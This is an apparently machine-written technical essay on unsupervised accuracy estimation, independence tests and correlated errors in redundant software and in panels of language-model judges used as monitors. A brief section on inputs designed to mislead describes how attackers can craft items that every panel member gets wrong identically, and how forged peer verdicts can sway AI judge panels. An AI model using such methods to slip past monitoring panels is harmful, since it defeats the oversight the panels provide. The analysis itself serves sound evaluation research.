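Platanios and colleagues did not expect real classifiers to meet the independence assumption either. When errors are dependent, the agreement equations have infinitely many solutions, so the researchers chose the one with the least dependence. In experiments on two real datasets, this and related methods came within a few percentage points of the true error rates. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, later added logical constraints between the different questions that classifiers answer. For example, if no item can belong to two categories, a classifier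 that assigns an item to the first and another that assigns it to the second cannot both be right.

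## Testing whether the checkers are independent

The grades calculated from three members' votes are reliable only if the members' errors are independent. A monitor without an answer key can't see the errors, but the votes are sometimes inconsistent with independence. The simplest check uses the covariances of the votes.

### Which covariances independent members can have

If two members' errors are independent, both vote B on a share (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the A items and on a share b₁b₂ of the B items. Over the whole test, they both vote B on a share

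f₁₂ = P(A)(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) + P(B)b₁b₂.

Each member on its own votes B on a share fᵢ = P(A)(1 − aᵢ) + P(B)bᵢ. Subtracting f₁f₂ from f₁₂ and using P(A) + P(B) = 1 leaves

Δ₁₂ = P(A)P(B)(a₁ + b₁ − 1)(a₂ + b₂ − 1) = P(A)P(B)d₁d₂,

where dᵢ is again a member's two label accuracies added together, minus one. The product of the three covariances is therefore

C = Δ₁₂Δ₁₃Δ₂₃ = (P(A)P(B))³(d₁d₂d₃)².

This can't be negative, even if some members do worse than guessing. If none of the covariances is zero, three independent members must have either three positive covariances or one positive and two negative, so they can't have exactly one negative covariance, or three. It's also impossible for exactly one covariance to be zero, because a member whose d is zero has zero covariance with both of the others.

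The sign of C also determines whether the prevalence estimate makes sense. The quadratic equation for the prevalence gives P(A)P(B) = C/(D² + 4C), where D is the three-way covariance. If C is positive, this product lies between 0 and 1/4, so there are always two shares that add up to 1 and have that product. No such shares exist when C is negative, and the estimated prevalence either falls outside the range from 0 to 1 or, if 4C is larger in magnitude than D², is a complex number, which involves the square root of a negative number.

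In his paper on streaming algorithms, Corrada-Emmanuel lists four signs that the independence assumption has failed:

- The equations have no solution, as happens when exactly one covariance is zero.
- The solutions are complex numbers.
- An estimated prevalence or accuracy is below 0 or above 1.
- The solutions are irrational, meaning that they contain a square root that does not simplify to a ratio of whole numbers.

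The last sign is a warning because every true prevalence or accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 237/281.

An accuracy above 1 can also come from a misprint. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel's formula for accuracy on A items has the wrong sign on one term. For the first member in the earlier 1,000-item example, it gives 110% instead of 80%.

### The three judges of PaLM 2

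The verdicts that Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues collected on PaLM 2's 281 answers fail the sign test. The table compares the number of times each pair of judges both answered B ("correct") with the number expected if their votes were unrelated.

| Pair | Both answered B | Expected if unrelated | Covariance × 281² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, Mistral Large | 120 | 122.0 | −570 |
| Claude Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo | 34 | 22.6 | 3,209 |
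| Mistral Large, GPT-4 Turbo | 46 | 42.5 | 988 |

One covariance is negative and two are positive, so their product is negative. The quadratic then requires two shares that add up to 1 and have a product of 0.91, but the product of two such shares can't exceed 0.25. Its solutions are therefore complex (0.5 ± 0.81i). This rules out exact independence on this test, and the method can't grade the judges.

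But the contradiction depends on a shortfall of two items. If Claude Haiku and Mistral Large had both accepted 123 answers instead of 120, with the same individual totals, all three covariances would have been positive. Their actual covariance is −570/281², or −0.0072. If their votes were unrelated, chance would typically produce a covariance of about

√(0.48 × 0.52 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 281) ≈ 0.0088

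in either direction, a figure called the standard error. The observed value is only about 0.8 standard errors below zero, and chance would produce one at least that low about one time in five. The same covariance would be two standard errors below zero only on a test about six times as long.

The test is especially unreliable here because Mistral Large was close to guessing. If errors were independent, the expected covariance between Mistral Large and Claude Haiku, given their accuracies from the answer key, would be 0.0040, less than half the standard error. Three judges with these accuracies and independent errors would fail the sign test about four times in ten.

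The answer key makes it possible to calculate the covariance between each pair of judges' errors directly, separately for the right and wrong answers. None of the six results is more than about two standard errors from zero. The judges may well share some errors, but even with the key, 281 items are too few to be sure.

### Exact independence is too strict a standard

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* describes irrational solutions as a nearly perfect detector of correlated errors. The mathematical claim is sound because, if the errors on a test have exactly zero correlation, the true prevalence solves the quadratic, so both solutions are ratios of whole numbers. An irrational solution therefore proves that some correlation on that test is not exactly zero.

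This proves very little, because members with no tendency to fail together almost never show exactly zero correlation on a finite test. Claude Haiku recognised 136 of PaLM 2's 237 mistakes and Mistral Large recognised 26. For zero correlation, the number of mistakes that both recognised would have to be 136 × 26/237 = 14.9, which is impossible because it isn't a whole number. When the number of A items is prime, two members can't have exactly zero correlation on them unless one member gets them all right or all wrong.

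Even when zero correlation is possible with whole numbers of items, it is rare. The earlier example with 1,000 items was built to have exactly independent errors. If three members with no tendency to fail together got the same numbers of items right as the members in that example, their votes would show exact independence in only about one test in ten million.

*Independence Tests* acknowledges in its appendix that small samples from independent processes will seldom meet its definition of independence. Corrada-Emmanuel reports irrational solutions every time in the employment experiments, even though the networks' errors were nearly independent. An alarm that goes off on almost every test can't help a monitor tell harmless correlations from serious ones.

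*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* also reverses the usual names for an alarm's mistakes. Correlated members sometimes produce rational solutions, so the irrationality check raises no alarm when it should. The paper calls these cases "false positives", but engineers and statisticians normally call them false negatives. A false positive is an alarm without a fault. If "fault" means a real tendency to fail together, the check produces false positives almost all the time.

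It can also miss the most extreme kind of dependence. Suppose the second member in the 1,000-item example copies every answer from the first. The equations then have a solution in which the first member's answers are the answer key. Both members get grades of 100% on each label, although their true accuracies are 80% on one label and 60% on the other. The third member, whose true accuracy is 80% on both labels, gets grades of 44% and 74%. All the estimates are rational and between 0 and 1, and all three covariances are positive.

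Corrada-Emmanuel associates rational solutions from correlated members with random performance. This example shows that they can also occur when no member is guessing.

### What a fourth member adds

Three members' votes provide no spare equations for checking the grades, but four members' votes provide 15 equations for nine unknowns. The monitor can grade each of the panel's four overlapping trios separately. This gives four estimates of the prevalence and three estimates of each member's accuracy on each label. If the errors are exactly independent, all the estimates of the same quantity agree.

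There is also a quicker check that uses only the covariances. Under independence,

Δ₁₂Δ₃₄ = Δ₁₃Δ₂₄ = Δ₁₄Δ₂₃,

because each product equals (P(A)P(B))²d₁d₂d₃d₄. Suppose a fourth member with 70% accuracy on both labels joins the panel in which the second member copies the first. The two copies have a covariance of 0.25, and the third and fourth members have a covariance of 0.045, so Δ₁₂Δ₃₄ is 0.01125. Each of the other two products is 0.00135. The difference exposes the copying that the three-member check missed. On real tests, the products will differ somewhat by chance, so the monitor again has to compare the difference with its standard error.

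*Independence Tests* conjectures that if all four trios give the same estimates, the members' errors must have zero correlation. This can't be true as stated. Suppose four students copy their answers from the same faulty answer sheet, and each makes occasional copying slips independently of the others. The four trios then give exactly the same estimates, but those estimates measure how accurately the students copied the sheet. Wherever the sheet is wrong, most of the students are wrong together, so their errors are correlated. Agreement among the trios is evidence that one hidden list of labels explains the votes, but that list may differ from the answer key.

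The same paper proves a related result for members that estimate numbers instead of choosing labels. Trios of these members can also agree if every pair of members has the same error covariance, even when that covariance is far from zero.

A panel can pass the covariance check even if only three of the four members share a source. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) proves this for members that depend on the true label only through a hidden source. The fourth member is connected to the other three only through that source, so the source's answers can again replace the key.

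### Experiments on four datasets

*Independence Tests* tested the comparison of trios on three standard datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained four classifiers of different types, such as a neural network and a decision tree, on separate or nearly separate sets of attributes. They report choosing the experiments in which the classifiers came closest to independence, so the results do not show how the method performs on ordinary panels.

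The two-norm dataset contains 7,400 artificial items from two bell-shaped clouds of points. The researchers trained the classifiers on 2,000 items and tested them on the rest. The average error covariance between pairs of classifiers was at most about 0.002 in size for either label, and accuracy estimates from different trios agreed to within about 1%. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, the average covariance was 0.006 for one label and 0.067 for the other. The trios estimated accuracy well on the first label but inconsistently on the second. On the mushroom dataset, where classifiers separate edible from poisonous species, the estimates were about equally noisy for both labels.

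These results suggest that disagreement among trios can indicate which label the members' shared errors affect. Because they cover only one selected experiment per dataset, they don't show how large a disagreement should count as a warning.

In another study, Corrada-Emmanuel used failed solutions to reject unsuitable panels of three. He tried 300 ways of dividing the attributes in each of three datasets: two-norm, mushroom and "adult", in which classifiers predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. He trained each classifier on 200 items and repeated the training and testing ten times for each division. Sensible solutions were harder to obtain on mushroom than on the other two datasets.

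He then measured how far the surviving estimates lay from a surface that must contain the true grades, whatever the correlations. He called the relation between this distance and the members' error correlations "suggestive but not conclusive". The test has a deeper problem, because any exact solution for three members should lie on this surface, however dependent the members are. The surface consists of the grades that fit each member's own vote totals, and every exact solution fits those totals. Any nonzero distance must therefore come from rounding or from how the estimates were calculated.

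Three worked examples in *The logic of NTQR evaluations* show more directly how useful the warning signs are. One is the demonstration on artificial items described earlier. In each example, Corrada-Emmanuel tested three classifiers on 1,000 items, 400 of which had the true label A.

| Test | Solution | Estimated A items | Largest error in an accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-norm | irrational, within range | 362 | 4.6 points |
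| Adult, first panel | complex | none | none |
| Adult, second panel | irrational, within range | 211 | 24.1 points |

The complex solution was a useful warning because it stopped the monitor from grading the first adult panel. Irrationality did not distinguish the good two-norm estimates from the poor estimates for the second adult panel. That panel's estimates were all between 0 and 1, yet they put one member's accuracy on A items at 79.6% when it was 55.5%. The paper presents this test as a success because most of the estimated accuracies were closer to the truth than majority voting's estimates, but a monitor who relied on the estimated prevalence would have missed almost half of the A items.

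### Blind spots near guessing

One member of the second adult panel was right on 87.5% of the A items but only 24% of the B items, so its d was 0.115. This put the panel near the blind spot of exact guessing, where even a small correlation between errors can badly distort the grades.

The reason is clear from the formula for two members whose errors may be correlated. If Γ(A) and Γ(B) are the covariances of their errors on the two kinds of item, then

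Δ₁₂ = P(A)P(B)d₁d₂ + P(A)Γ(A) + P(B)Γ(B).

The first term measures how well the members track the true labels, and it shrinks as either member approaches guessing. The other two terms may not shrink. In the 1,000-item example, the first two members have d₁ = d₂ = 0.4 and a covariance of 0.03. An error covariance of 0.01 on each label would raise the total covariance to 0.04. If d₁ were only 0.1, the covariance would be 0.0075 with no error covariance, and an error covariance of 0.01 would more than double it. An error covariance of −0.01 would instead make the total negative.

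This happened with Claude Haiku and Mistral Large. The relationship between their answers and the true labels contributed 0.0040 to their covariance, and the correlation between their errors contributed −0.0112. The sign test failed because Mistral Large's answers tracked the true labels so weakly that a modest correlation between the errors, possibly due to chance, outweighed the positive contribution.

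At a blind spot, shared errors can also be mistaken for accuracy. If several members' votes are unrelated to the true labels but depend on the same irrelevant feature, such as the length of an answer, the votes still have positive covariances. The calculation attributes these covariances to accuracy and rates the members highly.

### Modelling members that depend on each other

A monitor who finds dependence can try to account for it in the calculation. Jaffe and colleagues assume that the members fall into groups, each with its own hidden source, and that the sources' errors are independent. The usual covariance formula then holds for two members from different groups, but generally not for two from the same group.

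The method scores each pair of members by applying the four-member check to that pair with every possible pair of other members and adding up the discrepancies. Pairs with high scores probably share a source, so the method puts both members in the same group. It then estimates each source's answers from its group's votes, using the methods for independent members with the source in place of the answer key. Finally, it treats the sources as independent members and estimates their accuracies.

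The researchers tested this on data from the DREAM challenge, an international competition to detect cancer mutations in DNA. Laboratories had submitted more than a hundred programs, and each dataset had over 100,000 items. On one dataset with 124 programs and a published answer key, pairs with high scores reliably had correlated errors. The table gives each method's error rate, averaged over the two labels, when it combined all the programs' votes.

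| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Assumes independence, estimates accuracies | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Assumes independence, knows true accuracies | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Models groups | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Best single program | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

The method that assumes independence did no better when given the programs' true accuracies, so better accuracy estimates alone would not have closed the gap. Modelling the groups reduced errors on all three datasets, though on the second the best single program was still more accurate than any combination.

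The method works less well when one group makes up much of the panel. In a simulation with 20 members and 10,000 items, Jaffe and colleagues made some members depend on one source and kept the rest independent. When the group had up to six members, their method performed about as well as one given the true structure. Its accuracy declined as the group grew towards ten, because it failed more often to identify which members belonged together.

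## When all members fail in the same way

In the simulation by Jaffe and colleagues, dependent members became harder to identify as their group grew. In the extreme case, the group is the whole panel and every member gives the same wrong answer. The members then all agree, just as they would if they were all correct, so no calculation on the answers alone can detect the mistake.

### Two worlds with the same votes

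Suppose all three judges accept one of PaLM 2's answers. The following argument shows why their votes can't reveal a silent failure:

1. In one possible world, the answer is correct and all three judges are right. In another, it is incorrect and all three are wrong.
2. The votes are (B, B, B) in both worlds.
3. A calculation that uses only the votes has the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same result.
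4. If that result is an alarm, it is a false alarm in the world where the judges are right. If it is silence, it misses the error in the world where they are wrong.

The argument extends to whole tests, because each item's true label can vary separately. The judges agreed on 45 of PaLM 2's 281 answers, so the same votes could hide anywhere from 0 to 45 silent failures. According to the answer key, there were 15. An alarm that caught every possible silent failure would have to go off on every test with at least one unanimous vote, even if all the members had perfect scores.

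A monitor can estimate the number of silent failures by assuming that members' errors are independent, but this estimate can miss failures that all members share. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, three members with independent errors all gave the same wrong answer on 16 items. Suppose that 50 of the B items on which all three voted B are really As. There are now 66 silent failures. The votes haven't changed, so the method still estimates 16. It also still estimates the members' accuracy on the A items at 80%, 60% and 80%, when the true figures are 67%, 50% and 67%. The votes still fit independence perfectly, so the checks for dependence don't detect the problem.

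A monitor can expose some shared errors by asking questions whose answers have a known logical relation. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana gave language models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true. If two models each accept both claims, a monitor can tell that both are wrong without doing the arithmetic.

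But two models may both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, and would be correct if the false claim were the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of such errors can't be determined without labels. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset.

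To rule out one of the two worlds, a monitor needs information from outside the panel, such as a person's spot checks. That source must not share the panel's mistake. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) considers using reference answers to estimate how much AI judges' errors overlap. If the people who wrote them have the same biases as the judges, the estimate is wrong and nothing reveals the error.

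### Three panels with the same error rate

How often silent failures occur depends on how the members' errors overlap. In the earlier example, three members choose between two labels and each is wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of items.

Now suppose the three always fail together on 1% of items, perhaps because they all learned the same false fact. Each member must then be wrong on 1/11 of the remaining items to keep its overall error rate at 10%. If those other errors are independent, the silent failure rate is

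0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ = 0.0107, or 1.07%.

Finally, suppose all three members are always right on the same 80% of the items. The other 20% are hard, and each member gets half of them wrong, independently of the others. Each member's error rate is again 10%, and the silent failure rate is 0.2 × 0.5³ = 2.5%.

| Source of the errors | All right | Split vote | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
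| Joint failure on 1% of items | 74.4% | 24.5% | 1.07% |
| 20% of items are hard | 82.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |

The panel with the most silent failures sets off the fewest alarms, so anyone who chose a panel for its low alarm rate would pick the worst one. About one in 730 unanimous answers is wrong when errors are independent, compared with one in 70 when the members fail jointly on 1% of items and one in 34 when a fifth of the items are hard.

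Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues advise making an ensemble large enough that a few members are more likely to fail than all of them at once. How much this helps depends on why the members fail. With ten members, the silent failure rate falls to one in ten billion if errors are independent, but only to 0.02% if a fifth of the items are hard. If all the members fail together on 1% of items, the rate stays at 1% regardless of the ensemble's size.

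How often pairs of members fail together doesn't determine the number of silent failures either. Suppose each of three members makes 100 errors on 1,000 items, and each pair shares 10 of them, as independence predicts. There are no silent failures if the three pairs share different items, but there are 10 if they all share the same items. The vote splits on 270 items in both cases.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that pairwise statistics can't determine how often three or more members are all wrong. Chen tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the joint error rates of every pair predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain. The problems were open-ended, so the models may have given different wrong answers, in which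 case comparing their answers would have revealed the failure.

### Why separately built versions fail together

The panel with hard items is a small example of a result from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification. A computer runs all the programs on each input and uses the majority's output. People who use this method hope that programmers who don't communicate will make unrelated mistakes.

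Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work is not enough. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs from input to input. Independence would give only (E[θ])². The two are equal only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult.

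In the panel with hard items, θ is 0.5 on 20% of items and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.04, so two members are both wrong on 0.01 + 0.04 = 5% of items, five times as many as independence predicts. No member influences another, but members fail only on hard items, so when one fails, the chance that another fails on the same item is 50% rather than 10%.

The result holds on average over all the programs that people might write, so two particular programs could still fail on entirely different inputs. But it means that training classifiers separately can't guarantee that they will make independent errors, because items with the same true label usually differ in difficulty.

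Even slight differences in difficulty between inputs can make a majority vote less reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on about one input in 5,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With these differences in difficulty, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. If more than half of programmers' programs would fail on an input, adding programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

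### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee invented the figures in their examples because little data existed. Knight and Leveson reported a large test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other.

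Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used different tests for each program to avoid removing the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They acknowledged that this comparison could not reveal a fault common to all 28.

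Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. Instead this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

The published counts also show how often small panels would have failed together. The table averages over every possible panel of one, two or three programs.

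| Programs chosen | Inputs per million on which all fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 702 | 702 |
| Two | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Three programs failed together about 7,000 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, though only about once in a million inputs. Redundancy still helped a lot, since a majority vote among three programs failed on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 702 for a single program.

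Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped much more than the average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

Some of these joint failures came from a shared misunderstanding. For example, the specification asked whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed on 231 inputs because of this mistake. Another failed on 37, all of them among the 231.

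About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove individual mistakes but leave shared misconceptions in place. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later studied a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

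The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would apply to other programs, but they noted that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had made several of the common mistakes.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment's programming methods were too casual, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

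In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, although different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

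Another objection matters more for alarms. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that the experiment counted a system as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong results differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable result has failed too. That is true of an aircraft's controls, which have to keep working, but an alarm only has to reveal an error, and differing wrong results do that. The counts of joint failures are therefore an upper limit on how many would go undetected.

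The best evidence against the charge of casual methods is a NASA-led experiment of similar size, with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, it used methods close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which Lyu, another of the critics, wrote with Cai and Vouk, still described fault correlation as debatable.

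For a long time, high costs mostly limited the method to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Whether this improves reliability depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

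In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
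| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy and, on HuggingFace, other features. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

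More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder to detect by comparing the models. They may share more errors because they no longer miss easy questions and mainly miss those with a tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

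The researchers also used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because a judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not rates of silent failure. Gorbett and colleagues report that, in the same study, two models gave the same wrong answer on 17.7% of all HuggingFace questions and 9.2% of Helm questions. This reverses the earlier order because both models were wrong much more often on HuggingFace. The figures describe pairs, so they can't show how often larger panels would all give the same wrong answer.

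Random choice is also a weak standard of comparison. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong option 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time when both are wrong, compared with 33.3% if they chose among the wrong options at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects the random standard because models favour certain positions in the list of options. These effects matter when looking for the cause of shared errors, but a check for disagreement misses an error that all the models share, whatever its cause.

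Multiple-choice tests can also hide failures, because a model may guess the right option. Chen put 79 science questions to the same models in two forms, with and without answer options. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong.

Other studies have found shared errors in more specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 (5.7%). In a larger panel, *Nine Judges, Two Effective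 Votes* (2026) found all nine models wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

Language models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave for 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Between human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

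Models' replies outside a test can suggest which models are likely to fail together on it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how similar 38 models' replies to open-ended prompts were by compressing each pair of models' replies together. On all ten benchmarks, models with more similar replies tended to share more wrong answers. The relationship was modest, and it can't be used to identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

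### Inputs designed to mislead

None of the items in these measurements were chosen to deceive the panel. An attacker can search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and an input designed to fool one classifier often fools others, especially if they were trained on similar data. The attacker can then control how many hard items the panel receives. If every item were like the hard ones in the earlier example, the three members would be unanimously wrong on 12.5% of items instead of 2.5%.

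An attacker who could test inputs on the whole panel in advance could do even more damage by keeping only those that every member gets wrong in the same way. Even a panel with an excellent record on ordinary inputs might raise no alarm on any of these.

Judges that see one another's verdicts are open to another kind of attack. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes how fake verdicts attributed to fellow judges can mislead a panel of AI models.

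## How many errors disagreement catches in panels of language models

A panel that sometimes fails as a group can still be a useful alarm if most of its errors produce a split vote. On a test with an answer key, three measures show how useful it is:

- the share of errors flagged, meaning errors on items where the members disagree
- the share of unanimous answers that are wrong
- the share of items flagged, which a person may then have to review

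The results in Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* are enough to work out all three. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 human annotators. The error counts in the table are computed from the paper's figures for how often the models agreed and how accurate the majority was.

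| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 681 of 1,000 | 68% |
| Flagged items among those with any error | 681 of 710 | 96% |
| Flagged items among those the majority got wrong | 251 of 280 | 90% |
| Wrong answers among unanimous ones | 29 of 319 | 9% |

The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because every split vote contains an error if the question has one right answer. The 90% figure, the share of the majority's errors that disagreement caught, matters more to someone who would otherwise use the majority's answer. Reviewing 681 items at random would find about 68% of those errors, so choosing items by disagreement is a moderate improvement. The majority was right on 430 (63%) of the 681 flagged items.

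The share of errors flagged is also easy to inflate. Suppose a tenth member picks one of the three labels at random. It would break up two thirds of the unanimous votes, so the share of the original majority's errors that get flagged would rise from 90% to about 97%. But the panel would now flag about 894 items, and the remaining unanimous answers would still be wrong 9% of the time. Only these last two measures show that the new member adds no information.

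Some of the 29 silent failures may be matters of interpretation. At least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of the test on which the annotators disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, the models split their votes between different wrong labels.

### What "two effective votes" means

Kohli summarises the overlap between the models' errors as an effective sample size, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally stable. If k judges' errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it is 1/n times as large. Setting the two equal gives

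n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average. At the same correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

This explains why voting helped so little. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with similar error rates reached about 94%. Estimating each judge's reliability with Dawid and Skene's method lowered the real panel's accuracy to 70.7%. Even weighting the votes based on the judges' known accuracies raised it only to 72.2%.

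But the effective sample size doesn't measure how well a panel detects errors, because its formula uses only correlations between pairs. The nine models were wrong on 32.5% of items on average. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on 10.6% of items, while the nine models were all wrong on 5.1%.

Correlation also reduced the number of flags. If the errors had been independent, all nine models would have been right on only about 3% of items, instead of 29%, and a monitor would have had to flag almost the entire test. But Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

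### Why a panel that corrects poorly can detect well

The difference between correcting and detecting errors is clearer in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The majority vote of its 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, and the models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option.

These shared errors hurt the majority vote because the wrong answers clustered on one option, but a model that gave a different answer still showed up as a disagreement. At least one model was right on 300 of the 305 multiple-choice questions, so a silent failure was possible on at most five (1.6%).

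In the worst case, all 15 models chose the same wrong option on each of those five questions. Disagreement would still have flagged 43 of the majority's 48 errors (90%), and only five of the 100 unanimous answers would have been wrong. On another 22 questions, only one to three models were right, so the majority had little chance of being correct, but a single correct model was enough to split the vote.

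Disagreement again flagged many questions, at least 205 of them, or 67%. Someone relying on the best model alone would have had to review all of these to find at least 24 of its 29 mistakes. Adding more models might not expose the remaining five, since at least one of the questions depended on a document that no model had received.

### How much depends on the model being checked

When two models check each other, disagreement may not catch both models' errors equally well. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 321 sample questions from the US medical licensing examination. DeepSeek-R1 got 297 right and OpenAI's o1 pro got 253. The two gave the same answer on 257 questions, and that answer was wrong on 13 of them. On the 64 questions where they disagreed, R1 was right 53 times, o1 pro nine times and neither twice. Disagreement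 therefore caught 11 of R1's 24 errors and 55 of o1 pro's 68.

Disagreement therefore flagged 55 of o1 pro's 68 errors, but only 11 of R1's 24. The table compares these results with those of the larger panels, using the worst case for Colombian law.

| Answer being checked | Items flagged | Its errors flagged | Unanimous answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine models, sentence pairs | 68% | 90% | 9% |
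| Majority of 15 models, Colombian law | 67% | 90% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, checked by o1 pro | 20% | 46% | 5% |
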